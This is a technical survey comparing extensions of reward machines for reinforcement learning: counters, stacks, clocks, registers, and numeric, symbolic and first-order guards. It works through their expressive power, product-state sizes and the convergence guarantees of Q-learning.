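A counting reward automaton can compare a count with a constant M even though it can only test whether a counter is zero. Donnelly and colleagues set a task in which the agent sees A some number of times and then B, after which it must find C if it saw fewer than M A's and D otherwise. They argue that the automaton needs M states or M counters for this, because it cannot compare a counter with M. But a transition can add any constant, so a silent opening transition can add M to a single counter, and each A can subtract 1 until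 the counter reaches zero. If the counter is zero when B arrives, the agent saw at least M A's. One counter and a few states are enough for every M, although the counter still takes M + 1 different values.

### Unrolling a counter

Suppose N is at most 10. In u₀ the counter can hold any value from 0 to 10, which gives 11 configurations. In u₁ it can hold 1 to 10, which gives 10 more, because at 0 the silent move immediately ends the task. Unrolling gives an ordinary reward machine with 21 non-terminal states.

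No smaller ordinary machine gives the right reward on every label sequence. From ⟨u₁, j⟩, a run of exactly j C's earns the reward. From ⟨u₀, i⟩ with i at least 1, the agent needs a B and then exactly i C's, and from ⟨u₀, 0⟩ a B earns nothing. Any two of the 21 configurations therefore give different rewards on some continuation, so one state cannot represent both.

The learner's table is the same size for the ordinary machine and the counting machine. On a grid with 100 cells and four actions, it has 21 × 100 × 4 = 8,400 entries, where 21 is the number of states in the ordinary machine or configurations of the counting one.

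Bester and colleagues assume a maximum episode length H. This caps every counter at c_max, which is H times the largest amount that one transition can add, so the automaton has at most |U| × (c_max + 1)ᵏ non-terminal configurations. An ordinary machine with one state for each configuration outputs the same rewards. With a fixed episode length, counters therefore let the designer write a task more compactly but do not enlarge the set of tasks that a machine can express. The proof in the first section that no ordinary machine can handle the A-B-C task does not apply here, because it needs N to be unbounded and a fixed episode length bounds N.

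This qualifies their claim that the added power does not increase automaton complexity. They support it with a theorem that any ordinary reward machine has a counting equivalent with the same number of states and transitions, which never uses its counters. They also observe that the counting automaton for a task does not change as N grows, while the ordinary machine gets larger. Both points are correct for the automaton as drawn, which matters to whoever has to write or check it. Raising the limit on N from 10 to 1,000 takes the ordinary machine from 21 states to 2,001 and leaves the four rows above unchanged, but the complexity the learner faces grows at the same rate in both cases.

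An unrolled counter is an ordinary machine, so Lin and Zhang's regret bound applies to it if the learner knows the machine. Unrolling then mainly increases the memory and computation the learner needs, not the number of steps it must take in the environment.

### Counterfactual updates over counter values

Bester and colleagues extend the counterfactual update to counters and call the result counterfactual Q-learning. The ordinary update loops over the machine states after each real step. For each state, theirs also loops over every combination c of counter values, so it updates an entry q(s, u, c, a) for each non-terminal configuration ⟨u, c⟩.

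One of the office tasks asks the agent to collect all the mail, make one coffee for each item and deliver everything. The automaton has three non-terminal states and two counters. If the counters run up to 50, the loop makes 3 × 50 × 50 = 7,500 updates after every step, while an ordinary machine with three states needs three. The pseudocode loops over counter values starting from 1, so it never updates the starting configuration, in which both counters are zero. Including zero gives 3 × 51 × 51 = 7,803 updates.

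Many of these configurations can never occur. Suppose each coffee moves one unit from a mail counter to a coffee counter. With at most 50 items of mail, the automaton can reach 51 configurations while collecting, 1,275 while making coffee and 50 while delivering, a total of 1,376. Bester and colleagues suggest looping only over counter values that the learner has already encountered, which skips some of the unreachable configurations.

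They prove that the method converges to an optimal policy under the usual conditions for Q-learning. As with ordinary machines, this fails if the environment's state and the machine's configuration are linked, as they are in their letter environment. In that environment, the A cell turns into a B cell after N visits, and the agent sees only its position and the letter there. If N is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 10, the cell changes on the first visit with probability 1/10, and on the tenth visit with probability 1 if it hasn't changed already. An update that assumes the counter is at 9 during a first visit therefore uses the wrong probability. Varricchione and colleagues run a version in which the cell changes with probability ½ at every visit, which removes the problem.

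### Why two counters can simulate any computer

Bester and colleagues say their automata can model rewards expressible in any formal language. This claim relies on a textbook result that two counters are enough to simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Varricchione and colleagues credit the result to a 1967 book by Marvin Minsky.

The simulation splits the tape at the machine's reading head. The symbols to the left form one stack and those to the right another, each with the nearest symbol on top, and moving the head one cell takes a symbol off one stack and puts it on the other. If the symbols are 0 and 1, a single number n can represent a stack. An empty stack is 1, adding a symbol x changes n to 2n + x, and removing a symbol halves n and leaves the symbol as the remainder. The automaton uses three counters, one for each stack and a spare for the arithmetic.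 To double n, for example, it repeatedly subtracts 1 from n and adds 2 to the spare counter until n reaches zero, and then moves the total back.

To reduce the number of counters to two, the automaton encodes the three values a, b and c as the single number 2ᵃ × 3ᵇ × 5ᶜ. For example, the values 2, 1 and 0 become 4 × 3 × 1 = 12. Adding 1 to b multiplies the number by 3, giving 36. The value of b is zero exactly when 3 does not divide the number. The automaton uses the second counter to multiply, divide and test for divisibility.

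The construction proves what two counters can express, but it would make an impractical reward function. If a, b and c are all 10, the packed number is about 590 trillion, and adding 1 to b takes at least that many silent moves during one step of the environment. A person would have to factorise the counter to read a, b and c from it. Because two counters can express so much, no algorithm can answer every question about what such an automaton will do, which is a problem for anyone who wants to check one.

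The silent moves also invalidate the size bound on the product MDP. The cap c_max assumes that the automaton makes one transition per environment step, but an automaton that can add to its counters in silent moves can exceed any such cap. The simple size bound therefore does not apply to automata with the full expressive power.

### Stacks

Varricchione and colleagues propose a more modest extension, the pushdown reward machine, written ⟨U, u₀, F, Σ, Γ, Z, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩. Γ is a finite set of stack symbols and Z is the initial stack symbol. The transition function δᵤ takes the machine state, the label and the top stack symbol, and returns the next state and a possibly empty string of symbols that replaces the top one. The reward δᵣ depends on the same three inputs. This machine can make silent moves too, but never in a situation where it could also read a label, which keeps it deterministic.

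Reward machines with a stack express tasks in the deterministic context-free languages, which include tasks with nested structure such as matching brackets. This class contains every regular language. It also contains every language that a single counter can handle, because a stack can imitate a counter by holding one token per unit above a bottom marker. The task "A N times, then B N times, then C N times" is outside the class, because removing a token for each B empties the stack and leaves nothing to compare with the C's. Two counters can handle that task.

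In their running example, an agent must find a treasure in a maze and then walk back to the exit along exactly the path it came by. On the way to the treasure, the machine adds each move (up, down, left or right) to the stack. On the way back, it removes the top symbol when the agent makes the opposite move. If the agent went right, right and up, the stack holds up, right, right from top to bottom, and only the moves down, left, left will clear it.

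A policy for this machine can take as input the whole stack or only the top k symbols. A full-stack policy needs an entry for every possible stack. With four directions and up to 20 stored moves, there are 1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4²⁰ stacks, about 1.47 trillion. A policy that uses only the top symbol has to distinguish five cases, the four directions and an empty stack. Walls make many of the full stacks impossible, but the number left still grows exponentially with path length.

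Varricchione and colleagues state the general bounds for episodes of n steps. Let g be the number of stack symbols, m the maximum number of symbols one transition can add, and e the maximum number of silent moves that can add symbols between two labels. The table of a full-stack policy grows by a factor of at most order g^(nm(e+1)) when g is at least 2, and of order nm(e+1) when g is 1. For a top-k policy, the factor is of order gᵏ when g is at least 2 and of order k when g is 1, and it doesn't depend on the episode length.

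A policy based only on the top k stack symbols can earn less reward than one based on the whole stack. In one example, the stack starts with between one and five paint stains, and the agent does best by ordering exactly one unit of soap per stain. An agent that sees only the top symbol cannot tell one stain from five. The best top-k policy earns as much as the best full-stack policy if any two product states with the same environment state, machine state and top k symbols also have the same optimal value and the same set of optimal actions.

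This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. The proof uses only the optimal actions, so it would still hold if all states with the same top-k view had an optimal action in common. In the maze, with a discount factor below 1, a stack of 3 moves has a higher value than a stack of 15 with the same top symbol, because the exit is nearer. The condition therefore fails, even though the agent can always choose the right direction from the top symbol alone.

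The test also takes a lot of computation, because it requires the optimal values of the full-stack problem, which a top-k policy is meant to avoid computing. It needs the environment's probabilities too, which a reinforcement learner does not have. For an infinite problem, Varricchione and colleagues suggest first capping the stack at the episode length. A designer will usually do better to reason about the task directly, as Varricchione and colleagues do for the maze.

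The convergence proof for Q-learning also does not apply to top-k policies. When the machine removes the top symbol, the next one comes from the hidden part of the stack, so the learner's next state depends on more than its current state and action. Varricchione and colleagues acknowledge that only the full-stack learner is certain to reach an optimal policy in the limit. They leave counterfactual updates for stacks to future work. With the full stack, these updates would have to run through every possible stack after each step, and a learner given only the top symbol could not work out which symbol would be on top after an imagined machine removed it.

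### Counters against stacks

For any task that a pushdown reward machine can express, Varricchione and colleagues construct a counting reward automaton with the same exponential bound on its number of configurations as the full stack. They also show that for some tasks an automaton with counters cannot do much better than this bound. Their example is the marked palindrome, a string of 0s and 1s followed by a marker x and then the same string reversed, such as 011x110.

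The argument resembles the one for the A-B-C task. Two different strings of m symbols need different endings, so they must leave the machine in different configurations before it reads the marker. There are 2ᵐ strings of length m, so the machine needs at least 2ᵐ configurations, however many counters it has. Since its number of states is fixed, the number of combinations of counter values must grow exponentially in m, and so must the policy's table.

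The same argument limits automata that make no silent moves. An automaton with three states and two counters that change by at most 1 per transition has at most 3 × 21 × 21 = 1,323 configurations after 20 steps. There are 1,048,576 binary strings of that length, so it cannot distinguish all of them. The claim that counters can express rewards in any formal language therefore depends on allowing silent moves, for which the size bound does not hold.

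The maze is the palindrome task with four letters. To compare the two kinds of machine on it, Varricchione and colleagues store the path in a counter as a number in base 4, which can reach about 1.1 trillion after 20 moves. Each transition can add only a constant, so the number of additions the automaton needs per step grows exponentially with the length of the path.

A stack that the policy sees in full is just as large, so the saving comes entirely from restricting what the policy sees. A designer could in principle restrict a counter-based policy's view too, for example by showing it only the last base-4 digit of a counter that encodes the path with its latest move last. The advantage of a stack is that its top symbol is a natural and readable thing to show. Other tasks give neither machine an advantage in size. For a run of 0s followed by an equal run of 1s, both tables grow only linearly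 with episode length. Varricchione and colleagues conclude that neither machine is better in general and that designers should choose case by case, preferring the stack when a top-k policy is enough and the size of the policy matters.

### Clocks

An ordinary reward machine can count steps, but it cannot measure how long an agent waits before acting. *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) defines a timed reward machine, which adds a finite set of clocks that all run at the same speed. A guard can compare a clock with a whole number, and a transition can reset clocks to zero. If coffee must arrive within 10 time units of pickup, for example, the machine resets a clock x when the agent picks up the cup and gives a reward of 1 at the office only if x ≤ 10.

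The agent chooses a pair (d, a), meaning "wait for d, then do a". The action takes one unit of time, so every clock advances by d + 1. Rewards can belong to transitions or machine states, and a state's reward or penalty builds up while the agent waits there. Discounting also depends on the time elapsed, so the Q-learning target multiplies the next value by γ^(d+1) instead of γ.

If time is measured in whole units, a machine with clocks has finitely many configurations even without a limit on episode length. Let M be the largest number in any guard. All clock values above M satisfy the same guards, so the learner can record them as a single value, "beyond M". Each clock then has M + 2 possible values, which is 12 in the coffee example, and a machine with |X| clocks has at most |U| × (M + 2)^|X| configurations. Counters and full stacks have no such built-in bound. For clocks, Roy and colleagues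 prove that an optimal policy exists in the product and that Q-learning converges to it. They also cap the waiting time at M, which does not reduce the best achievable return if waiting is never rewarded and the rest of the task still has a positive return.

**Real-valued time.** When the agent can wait for any real length of time, there may be no best policy. In one of Roy and colleagues' examples, the agent makes two moves and gets a reward of −1 per unit of time it waits before the first. If it waits longer than 0 but less than 1, the moves earn 5 and 7. If it doesn't wait, the first move earns −10 instead of 5, and if it waits a full unit, the second earns −10 instead of 7. With γ = 0.9, a wait of 0.1 gives a return of about 11.13. Shorter waits bring the return ever closer to 11.3, but a wait of 0 gives −3.7, so no wait is optimal. If the agent can only wait whole units of time, its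 best return is −3.7.

The learner must therefore aim for a nearly optimal policy, and it needs a finite set of clock values to learn over. One option is to divide time into equal steps. With two clocks, M = 14 and steps of 0.1, this gives 141² = 19,881 combinations of clock values and 141 possible waits, and finer steps increase both.

The other option, from the theory of timed automata (the finite automata with clocks on which these machines build), groups clock settings into regions. Two settings share a region if every clock has the same whole part, the same clocks are at whole numbers, and the fractional parts come in the same order. For example, x = 1.2 and y = 0.5 share a region with x = 1.3 and y = 0.9, but not with x = 1.6 and y = 0.5. Guards compare clocks only with whole numbers, and the order of the fractions determines which clock reaches its next whole number first. All settings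 in a region therefore satisfy the same guards now and can satisfy the same sequences of guards later.

A region determines which transitions are possible but not how waiting affects the return, so Roy and colleagues add corners, the whole-number points on the region's boundary. The region containing x = 1.2 and y = 0.5 has corners (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1). The learner's state records a region and its nearest corner, and an action picks a whole number of units to wait plus a small shift into a neighbouring region. The agent can therefore choose to wait just over one unit. Corners are enough because, when the discount factor is close to 1, the return is almost linear in the waiting times, and a linear function over a region has its highest value at a corner.

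That reasoning also limits the guarantee. Roy and colleagues prove that Q-learning on this abstraction comes within any chosen ε of optimal "for some discounting factor γ < 1". The factor must be close enough to 1 for the chosen ε, so the theorem does not cover every γ a designer might already be using.

The region version can be very large. For one taxi task with 500 environment states and five machine states, the product has 127,500 states when time is measured in whole units, and the learner visited 910 of them. With regions and corners, the product has more than 23 million states, and the learner visited 2,990.

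Trying every imagined clock value and wait after each step would be slow, so Roy and colleagues restrict the counterfactual update to clock values near the real ones and to waits that satisfy some guard. The update is sound because in their model the environment does not change while the agent waits. The next environment state depends on s and a but not on the wait d, so one real step shows what would have followed any other wait. This would not hold in traffic that moves during the wait. *Continuous-Time Reward Machines* (Falah, Guha and Trivedi, 2025) instead puts the environment's own timing into the machine, but according to Roy and colleagues the specifications in that line of work have no clock guards.

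Some specifications need an unlimited number of timers, because a fixed set of clocks cannot track every deadline. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) uses a logic whose formulas put time limits on real-valued measurements. One formula requires the agent to reach a target region eventually and, whenever it later leaves, to return within one time unit. Each departure starts a new timer while the machine keeps checking for further departures. The machine keeps a list in which each entry holds a clock value and a probability for each machine state. It uses probabilities because it treats measurements as noisy, so a position just inside the boundary counts as partly outside.

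Suppose that all the probability is in the watching state and the agent is just inside the boundary, where the machine assigns probability 0.6 to the agent being in the region. That 0.6 stays in the watching state. The remaining 0.4 splits evenly between the watching state and a new entry whose clock reads zero, so the list now holds 0.8 in the watching state and 0.2 in the new entry. The reward is a constant times the probability in accepting states. Here the constant is 0.1 and only the watching state is accepting, so the reward is 0.08.

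The list can grow without limit because, according to Bozkurt and colleagues, elapsed times are real numbers. They cap it at a fixed number of entries and treat anything that does not fit as a failure. They also show that a policy with the maximum expected return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. The converse does not hold, because a return of 1 requires all the probability to be in accepting states at every step, and a state with a running timer is not accepting. An agent that leaves the region and returns in time therefore satisfies the formula but earns less than 1.

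### Registers and stored values

The task monitor in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani, 2020) is an automaton with real-valued registers that record how well the agent carried out each part of the task. A compiler builds the monitor from a user's specification, such as "reach q, then reach p, while avoiding the obstacle and keeping fuel above zero".

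For that specification the monitor has four states and four registers. Register x₁ stores 1 minus the agent's distance from q when the monitor counts q as reached, and x₂ does the same for p. Registers x₃ and x₄ store the smallest distance from the obstacle and the lowest fuel level so far. The final reward is the smallest of the four register values. Suppose the agent is 0.4 from q and 0.3 from p when the monitor counts them as reached, its smallest distance from the obstacle is 0.5, and its lowest fuel level is 2. The registers then hold 0.6, 0.7, 0.5 and 2, so the reward is 0.5, and the learner can raise it only by staying farther from the obstacle.

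The monitor's transitions are nondeterministic, and the policy chooses among them. An agent that is 0.8 from q has reached it by the definition of "near", but the policy may bring it closer before taking the transition, since x₁ stores the distance at that moment. Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that a trajectory satisfies the specification exactly when some sequence of such choices gives it a positive reward.

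A reward that arrives only at the end is hard to learn from, so they also give partial credit to trajectories that stop early. The credit is a measure of how close the agent came to the next transition, plus a bonus for each stage of the monitor it completed. The bonus is large enough that a trajectory never scores less than one that stopped at an earlier stage. Unfinished trajectories always score less than finished ones, and the scores of finished trajectories do not change, so they keep their original ranking.

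Real-valued registers give the product MDP infinitely many states, so its values cannot be stored in a table. Jothimurugan and colleagues instead train one small neural network for each monitor state, with the environment state and the registers as inputs, using a method that scores whole trajectories rather than Q-learning. This approach lacks the convergence guarantee that a finite product provides, and it makes no counterfactual updates. Varricchione and colleagues point out that the registers are not used to define more complicated patterns of events. A compiled monitor has no cycles except self-loops, so it cannot express a task that repeats indefinitely.

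Donnelly and colleagues store values to express more tasks. They write their specifications in the Runtime Monitoring Language, which engineers use to check a running system's events against a rule. An event in this language can carry data, which a specification can bind to a variable and use later. One of their examples accepts an event a, then an event b with a number n, then c if n is above 2 and d otherwise. A counting reward automaton reads only named events that are true or false, so its designer would need a separate event for every value of n.

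The monitor's state is the part of the specification that remains to be satisfied, with the stored values filled in, and the agent sees it alongside the environment state. Because the stored values are unbounded, there may be infinitely many monitor states, and Donnelly and colleagues acknowledge that tabular Q-learning is then not guaranteed to converge. Feeding the stored numbers to a neural network would shorten the agent's input but would not restore the guarantee. Their experiments use tasks with finitely many monitor states, which an ordinary reward machine could also express after unrolling.

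## Definitions and guarantees for machines with numeric, symbolic or first-order guards

Registers let a machine store quantities. A machine can also respond to a quantity without storing it if the guards on its transitions test the quantity directly. Guards that test quantities or quantify over objects can make a machine's diagram much smaller than guards over named events would. However, the learner often still needs a table about as large as it would with named events, and someone still has to connect the guards to the environment.

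### Guards on a falling number

Levina and colleagues define the numeric reward machine for tasks in which a number measures how much is left to do. The number takes finitely many values, never rises, and has a goal value at which it stops. At each step the machine reads one of three signals: the number fell but is still above its goal, it is at its goal, or it is unchanged and still above its goal. These cover every case because the number never rises.

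In their delivery task, an agent on a grid collects boxes one at a time and takes each to a station. The number is the count of uncollected boxes, and its goal is zero. Two non-terminal states are enough:

| Machine state | Guard | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (looking for a box) | number fell or is at its goal | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁ (carrying a box) | at the station, number not at its goal | u₀ | 0 |
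| u₁ | at the station, number at its goal | end | 1 |

All other steps leave the machine's state unchanged. The same three rows work for any number of boxes. A counting reward automaton could be as compact, but it would store the count in its own memory. Here the environment keeps the count, and the machine only receives a signal when the count changes.

A learner therefore cannot find a policy directly from the compact machine. Suppose the environment state is the agent's position, one box lies to the left of the station and one to the right, and the best plan is to fetch the left one first. At the station in u₀, the agent should go left if both boxes remain and right if only the right-hand box remains. Both situations use the same entries q(station, u₀, a), so updates for one overwrite updates for the other. Position and machine state also do not determine whether the next delivery will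 end the task, so the product is not an MDP and the convergence proof for Q-learning does not apply. Adding the set of remaining boxes to the environment state would fix this but multiply the number of environment states by up to 2ᴺ for N boxes.

Levina and colleagues therefore translate the numeric machine into an ordinary one. The translation needs a list of the subtasks behind each number, and it replaces "the number fell" with specific events such as "box 1 collected". It assumes that the agent can complete the subtasks in any order and completes at most one per step. For N subtasks, they count 2ᴺ states and N! possible orders, so ten subtasks give 1,024 states and 3,628,800 orders.

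If the machine has one state per subset of boxes, the agent does not have to learn each order separately. Once it has learned the best way to finish from "boxes 3 and 7 remain", it can use it whichever order led there, so it has to compare only 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 choices of a next box. The number of orders matters when the machine has separate states for different orders, as the translation does to some extent. With two boxes, it produces separate states for carrying the last box after "1 then 2" and after "2 then 1", although the agent should behave identically in both. A translation that kept every order apart for ten boxes would have about 16 million states.

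### Agendas and coupled states

An agenda reward machine removes this duplication. It labels each state ⟨d, T, x⟩, where d is the state's distance from the initial state, T (the agenda) is the set of remaining unordered subtasks, and x is the current objective. States with the same label merge. In the two-box task, the state where the agent carries the last box has the label ⟨3, {}, station⟩ whichever box it collected first, so the machine shrinks from seven non-terminal states to six. The distance d separates stages that would otherwise share a label, such as the first and last visits to a in "a, then b, then a again". The agenda also shows which machine states the agent can still reach, and so which counterfactual updates remain sound after a box has vanished.

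With ten boxes, the agenda machine still has 1,023 states for looking and 1,023 for carrying. The coupled reward machine splits each looking state into one state per remaining subtask, and the agent occupies all of these at once. For example, at the start of the two-box task, the agent is in both ⟨0, {1, 2}, 1⟩ and ⟨0, {1, 2}, 2⟩. Splitting raises the total for ten boxes from 2,046 states to 6,143.

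The larger machine helps because each of its states has exactly one objective. The learner can keep one table per objective instead of one per machine state, so it needs 11 tables for ten boxes and a station. On a grid with 100 cells and four actions, that is 4,400 entries, compared with 818,400 for the agenda machine.

### How QCoRM chooses an order

QCoRM (Q-learning with coupled reward machines) learns on two levels. At the lower level, each real step updates the table of every subtask still on the agenda, so a step towards box 2 also provides data for reaching box 1. The algorithm makes no updates for boxes already collected, so their disappearance does not harm learning.

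At the upper level, QCoRM stores a number η(u) for each coupled state u, which estimates how many steps remain in the task. After each episode, η(u) moves a little towards the number of steps the agent actually needed from u. The agent usually picks the occupied state with the lowest η, and sometimes explores another. In the two-box example, η is 12 for starting with box 1 and 10 for starting with box 2, so the agent usually fetches box 2 first. The table of η values has an entry for each of the 6,143 coupled states, so it still grows exponentially, but the number of coupled states is no longer multiplied by the number of positions and actions.

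Learning each subtask separately can send the agent to a coffee cell that makes the whole errand longer, as in the hierarchical method for ordinary machines. Suppose the nearest coffee cell is 5 steps away and 10 steps from the office, while another is 6 steps away and 5 steps from the office. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for reaching coffee, the nearer cell has a value of 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 and the farther one 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. The coffee policy goes to the nearer cell, so the whole errand takes 15 steps instead of 11.

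QCoRM corrects this by reducing the reward for completing a subtask when the whole episode went badly. Let δ be the larger of two numbers: how many steps sooner the agent finished the subtask than in the best known solution, and how many steps longer the episode was than the shortest known. If δ is zero, the subtask earns its full reward R. If δ is above zero and ordinary steps earn nothing, the subtask earns γ^(δ+1) R. In the coffee example, going to the nearer cell finishes the subtask 1 step sooner but makes the episode 4 steps longer, so δ = 4 and the reward falls to 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. The nearer cell's value drops to 0.66 × 0.59 ≈ 0.39, which is below the farther cell's value. The algorithm can make this update only at the end of the episode, because the reward depends on the episode's length.

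Levina and colleagues prove that this reward preserves the optimality of Q-learning when the learner uses tables and no step before the end earns a positive reward. The guarantee does not hold when neural networks replace the tables. Because η counts steps, "optimal" here means the shortest episode, which may not be the best one if some cells carry a larger penalty than others.

The proof also gives each subtask a single optimal duration, which does not fit a task that repeats an objective. For example, suppose the task is "a, then b, then a, then c" on a line, with b at position 0, a at −2 and 3, and c at 4. The agent starts at 0. The best plan goes to −2, back to 0, on to 3 and then to 4, which takes 8 steps. QCoRM keeps one table for "reach a", so its policy for a must choose the same direction both times the agent is at 0. Always going left takes 12 steps and always going right takes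 10. An ordinary reward machine has a separate state for each stage, so an agent using one can learn the 8-step plan.

### Numbers in the reward instead of the guard

Earlier work by the same group, *Numeric Reward Machines* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2024), used "numeric" in a different sense: the distance to a target set the size of the reward. The paper compared two designs for a grid where the agent has to visit objects.

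In the "numeric–Boolean" design, the agent earns a small reward r whenever its distance to a target falls, and a larger reward R on arrival. This can lead the agent to wander instead of going to a target. If two targets of the same type lie in opposite corners, every move brings the agent closer to one of them, so it could collect r forever, for a discounted return of r/(1 − γ). The agent therefore takes the shortest path only if r < R(1 − γ), which is 0.1 for R = 1 and γ = 0.9. With a single target, stepping back and forth earns r only every other step, and the limit on r rises to R(1 − γ²)/γ ≈ 0.21.

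In the design they call "numeric", the agent earns −d at each step, where d is its distance from the target. They prove that this leads to the shortest path for one target whatever the parameters. For two or three targets in sequence, the agent settled on worse routes until they raised the terminal rewards from 0 to 10,000 and 100,000. They left the cause open, but a calculation suggests one. Suppose the agent stands next to the first target and the second is 20 cells beyond it. If the agent steps back and forth, its penalties are 2, 1, 2, 1 and so on, a discounted total of about 15 with γ = 0.9. If it reaches the first target, the penalty becomes its distance from the second, and the discounted total for walking there is about 101. Without a large reward at the end, the agent does better by never finishing the first subtask.

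### Arithmetic on the raw state

Krug and Neider define a symbolic reward machine, which doesn't use labels, as a tuple (L, Q, q₀, δ, σ). L is a logic whose formulas describe environment states, Q is a finite set of machine states, and q₀ is the initial machine state. δ is a set of transitions (p, φ, q). A transition takes the machine from p to q when the new environment state satisfies the guard φ, and its reward is a fixed number, σ(p, φ). They use linear real arithmetic, in which formulas combine linear inequalities such as x + 2y ≥ 3 with "and", "or" and "not". Any other logic would also work if an algorithm can always decide whether a formula has a solution and whether it holds for all values of its variables.

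In the office task, suppose the office covers the square from 7 to 8 on the x-axis and from 3 to 4 on the y-axis, and coffee counts only if it is hot. The guard for a successful delivery is then

7 ≤ x < 8 and 3 ≤ y < 4 and temperature ≥ 60.

A machine of this kind must be deterministic and complete. It is deterministic if no environment state satisfies two guards that lead from the same machine state to different ones. For each such pair of guards φ and φ′, a program called a solver can check this by searching for values that satisfy both. For example, "temperature ≥ 60" and "temperature ≤ 60" fail the check because both hold at exactly 60 degrees. The machine is complete if, in every machine state, each possible input satisfies at least one guard. The guards "temperature > 60" and "temperature < 60" are deterministic but incomplete, because neither holds at 60. A designer can fill such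 a gap by adding a self-loop with reward 0 whose guard is "none of the other guards holds".

A guard tests only the new environment state, so it cannot detect that a battery has lost charge since the previous step unless the state also records the earlier level. The outputs are constants, so the machine cannot give a reward of −d at distance d. Linear inequalities can describe only regions with straight edges, so a circular region needs a richer logic.

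Krug and Neider's learning algorithm, QSRM, takes a given machine and keeps one Q-table per machine state. It makes the usual counterfactual updates, with guards in place of labels. To prove that QSRM converges, they build the product MDP, whose transition probability from ⟨s, q⟩ to ⟨s′, q′⟩ under action a is

p(s′ | s, a) if some guard on a transition from q to q′ holds in s′, and 0 otherwise.

Determinism and completeness together ensure that each s′ leads to exactly one q′. Otherwise, the product's transition probabilities could sum to more than 1 (without determinism) or less than 1 (without completeness). With both properties, the product is an ordinary MDP. QSRM performs Q-learning on it with extra valid updates, and the usual convergence conditions apply. An agent can meet these conditions only in finite environments. For continuous ones, Krug and Neider use a neural network for each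 machine state and acknowledge that convergence is no longer guaranteed.

Their formal condition for determinism has a small gap because it compares only guards that lead to different states. It would allow two overlapping guards that lead to the same state, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 2. When both guards hold, the definition of a run doesn't determine which reward the agent gets, while the product in the proof adds the outputs of all satisfied guards and would give 3. Their informal description forbids any overlap, and designers should follow that stricter rule.

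### What replaces the labelling function

Arithmetic guards do not let a machine express more tasks. An ordinary machine behaves identically if a labelling function emits one event for each guard, exactly when that guard holds. Krug and Neider use this equivalence to predict that their algorithm and the standard one will produce the same results from the same random seeds. With guards, the environment only has to return a state and a reward, so the machine is compatible with environments in standard software libraries.

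The location of the office must still be specified somewhere. A labelling function specifies it in code attached to the environment, whereas in QSRM the user writes it into the machine's guards. Krug and Neider also describe two versions of an algorithm that infers the machine. In one, the user lists the formulas that may serve as guards. In the other, the user supplies only a template, such as "each coordinate lies in some interval", and the algorithm finds the thresholds. Choosing a template still takes some prior knowledge, because their convergence theorem requires that the template be able to express the true guards.

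*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* states that a labelling function must preserve enough information from the history for the labels to determine the reward and when the task ends. Guards over the raw state avoid the risk that a badly chosen label discards information the task needs.

Krug and Neider's approach works best when the raw state consists of a few meaningful numbers, such as coordinates and speeds. If the state is a camera image, no short linear formula over pixel values can express "the agent is in the office", but a labelling function can call an image classifier. Arithmetic guards also tie the machine to one layout. If the office moves, the designer must rewrite the guard, whereas an ordinary machine with an "office" event stays the same and only the labelling function changes. Separating the task from the layout in this way may suit a designer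 who has one task and many environments.

### Guards that see the whole history

*A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machine* (Zhou and Li, 2022) had already used the name "symbolic reward machine" for a more powerful machine. Its guards are true-or-false functions of the entire trajectory so far, and its rewards are numerical functions of it. In one of the paper's tasks, the agent must find a hidden key, unlock a door, drop the key and pick up a target. The machine for this task uses quantities such as the number of times the agent opened a door before finding the key. Such counts help a designer reward progress without rewarding the agent for repeating the same stage.

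Designers can also leave reward values as "holes" that an algorithm fills in from expert demonstrations. They can constrain these values, for example by requiring two rewards to sum to at most zero.

Zhou and Li's guards can be arbitrary functions of the trajectory, so a state of their product contains the full trajectory as well as the machine state. Because the trajectory grows at every step, no product state occurs twice in an episode. A table over product states would therefore be useless, and the convergence argument for finite products does not apply. In their setup the agent sees only the environment's own transitions, and neural networks, some with a recurrent memory, learn the policy. Zhou and Li also remark that their machines keep the useful properties of symbolic transducers, such as decidability, only under stricter conditions. When guards are arbitrary functions of the trajectory,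 no general procedure can check that two of them never hold together.

Krug and Neider object that these definitions make the transitions and rewards so complex that, in theory, the machine becomes unnecessary. In the office task, for example, a single reward function can return 1 when the latest step enters the office, an earlier step visited the coffee cell, and no step touched a decoration. A machine with one state and that function expresses the whole task, but its diagram gives the reader no information about the task.

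The objection is correct about expressive power, but it doesn't show that the machine is useless to designers. People could write any program as one large function, yet they still divide programs into parts. Zhou and Li's machine for the key task shows its stages as states and uses the history only for a few counts. The objection is stronger as a warning about guarantees. A definition that permits arbitrary history functions gives up the finite product and the solver checks for every machine, including those that don't need the extra power. Zhou and Li do not appear to have replied in print.

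Krug and Neider also object that the user must specify the whole structure, because Zhou and Li's method fills in values but does not find states or transitions. Krug and Neider's own QSRM has the same limitation, though their inference algorithm does not.

### Guards over objects

First-order logic can make statements about all or some objects of a kind. *FORM* uses it for the guards of its first-order reward machines, with constants that name objects and predicates that name properties such as "yellow". A guard can use "and", "or" and "not" to combine statements about a named object ("checkpoint 4 is here and blue"), about some objects or about all objects. One of its tasks combines "some" with a named object, since the goal is any green checkpoint except number 12.

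In the main example, an agent on a grid has to visit all yellow checkpoints, then any blue one, and then the goal. The first-order machine has three non-terminal states in a row, with three transitions: "all yellow", "some blue" and "goal". An ordinary machine needs a state for each subset of yellow checkpoints visited, and a separate transition for each checkpoint that could come next. With two blue checkpoints the sizes are as follows, leaving out self-loops:

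| Yellow checkpoints | Ordinary machine: states | Ordinary machine: transitions | First-order machine: states | First-order machine: transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 17 | 35 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 65 | 195 | 3 | 3 |

*FORM* evaluates a guard with "some" against only the latest label. It evaluates a guard with "all" against a buffer, a list of every label since the machine entered its current state, because an agent usually cannot be on all yellow checkpoints, for example, at once. A guard that requires all yellow checkpoints holds once each of them has appeared in the buffer. The machine empties the buffer at each transition, so in the task "any blue, then all yellow" a yellow checkpoint visited before the blue one does not count.

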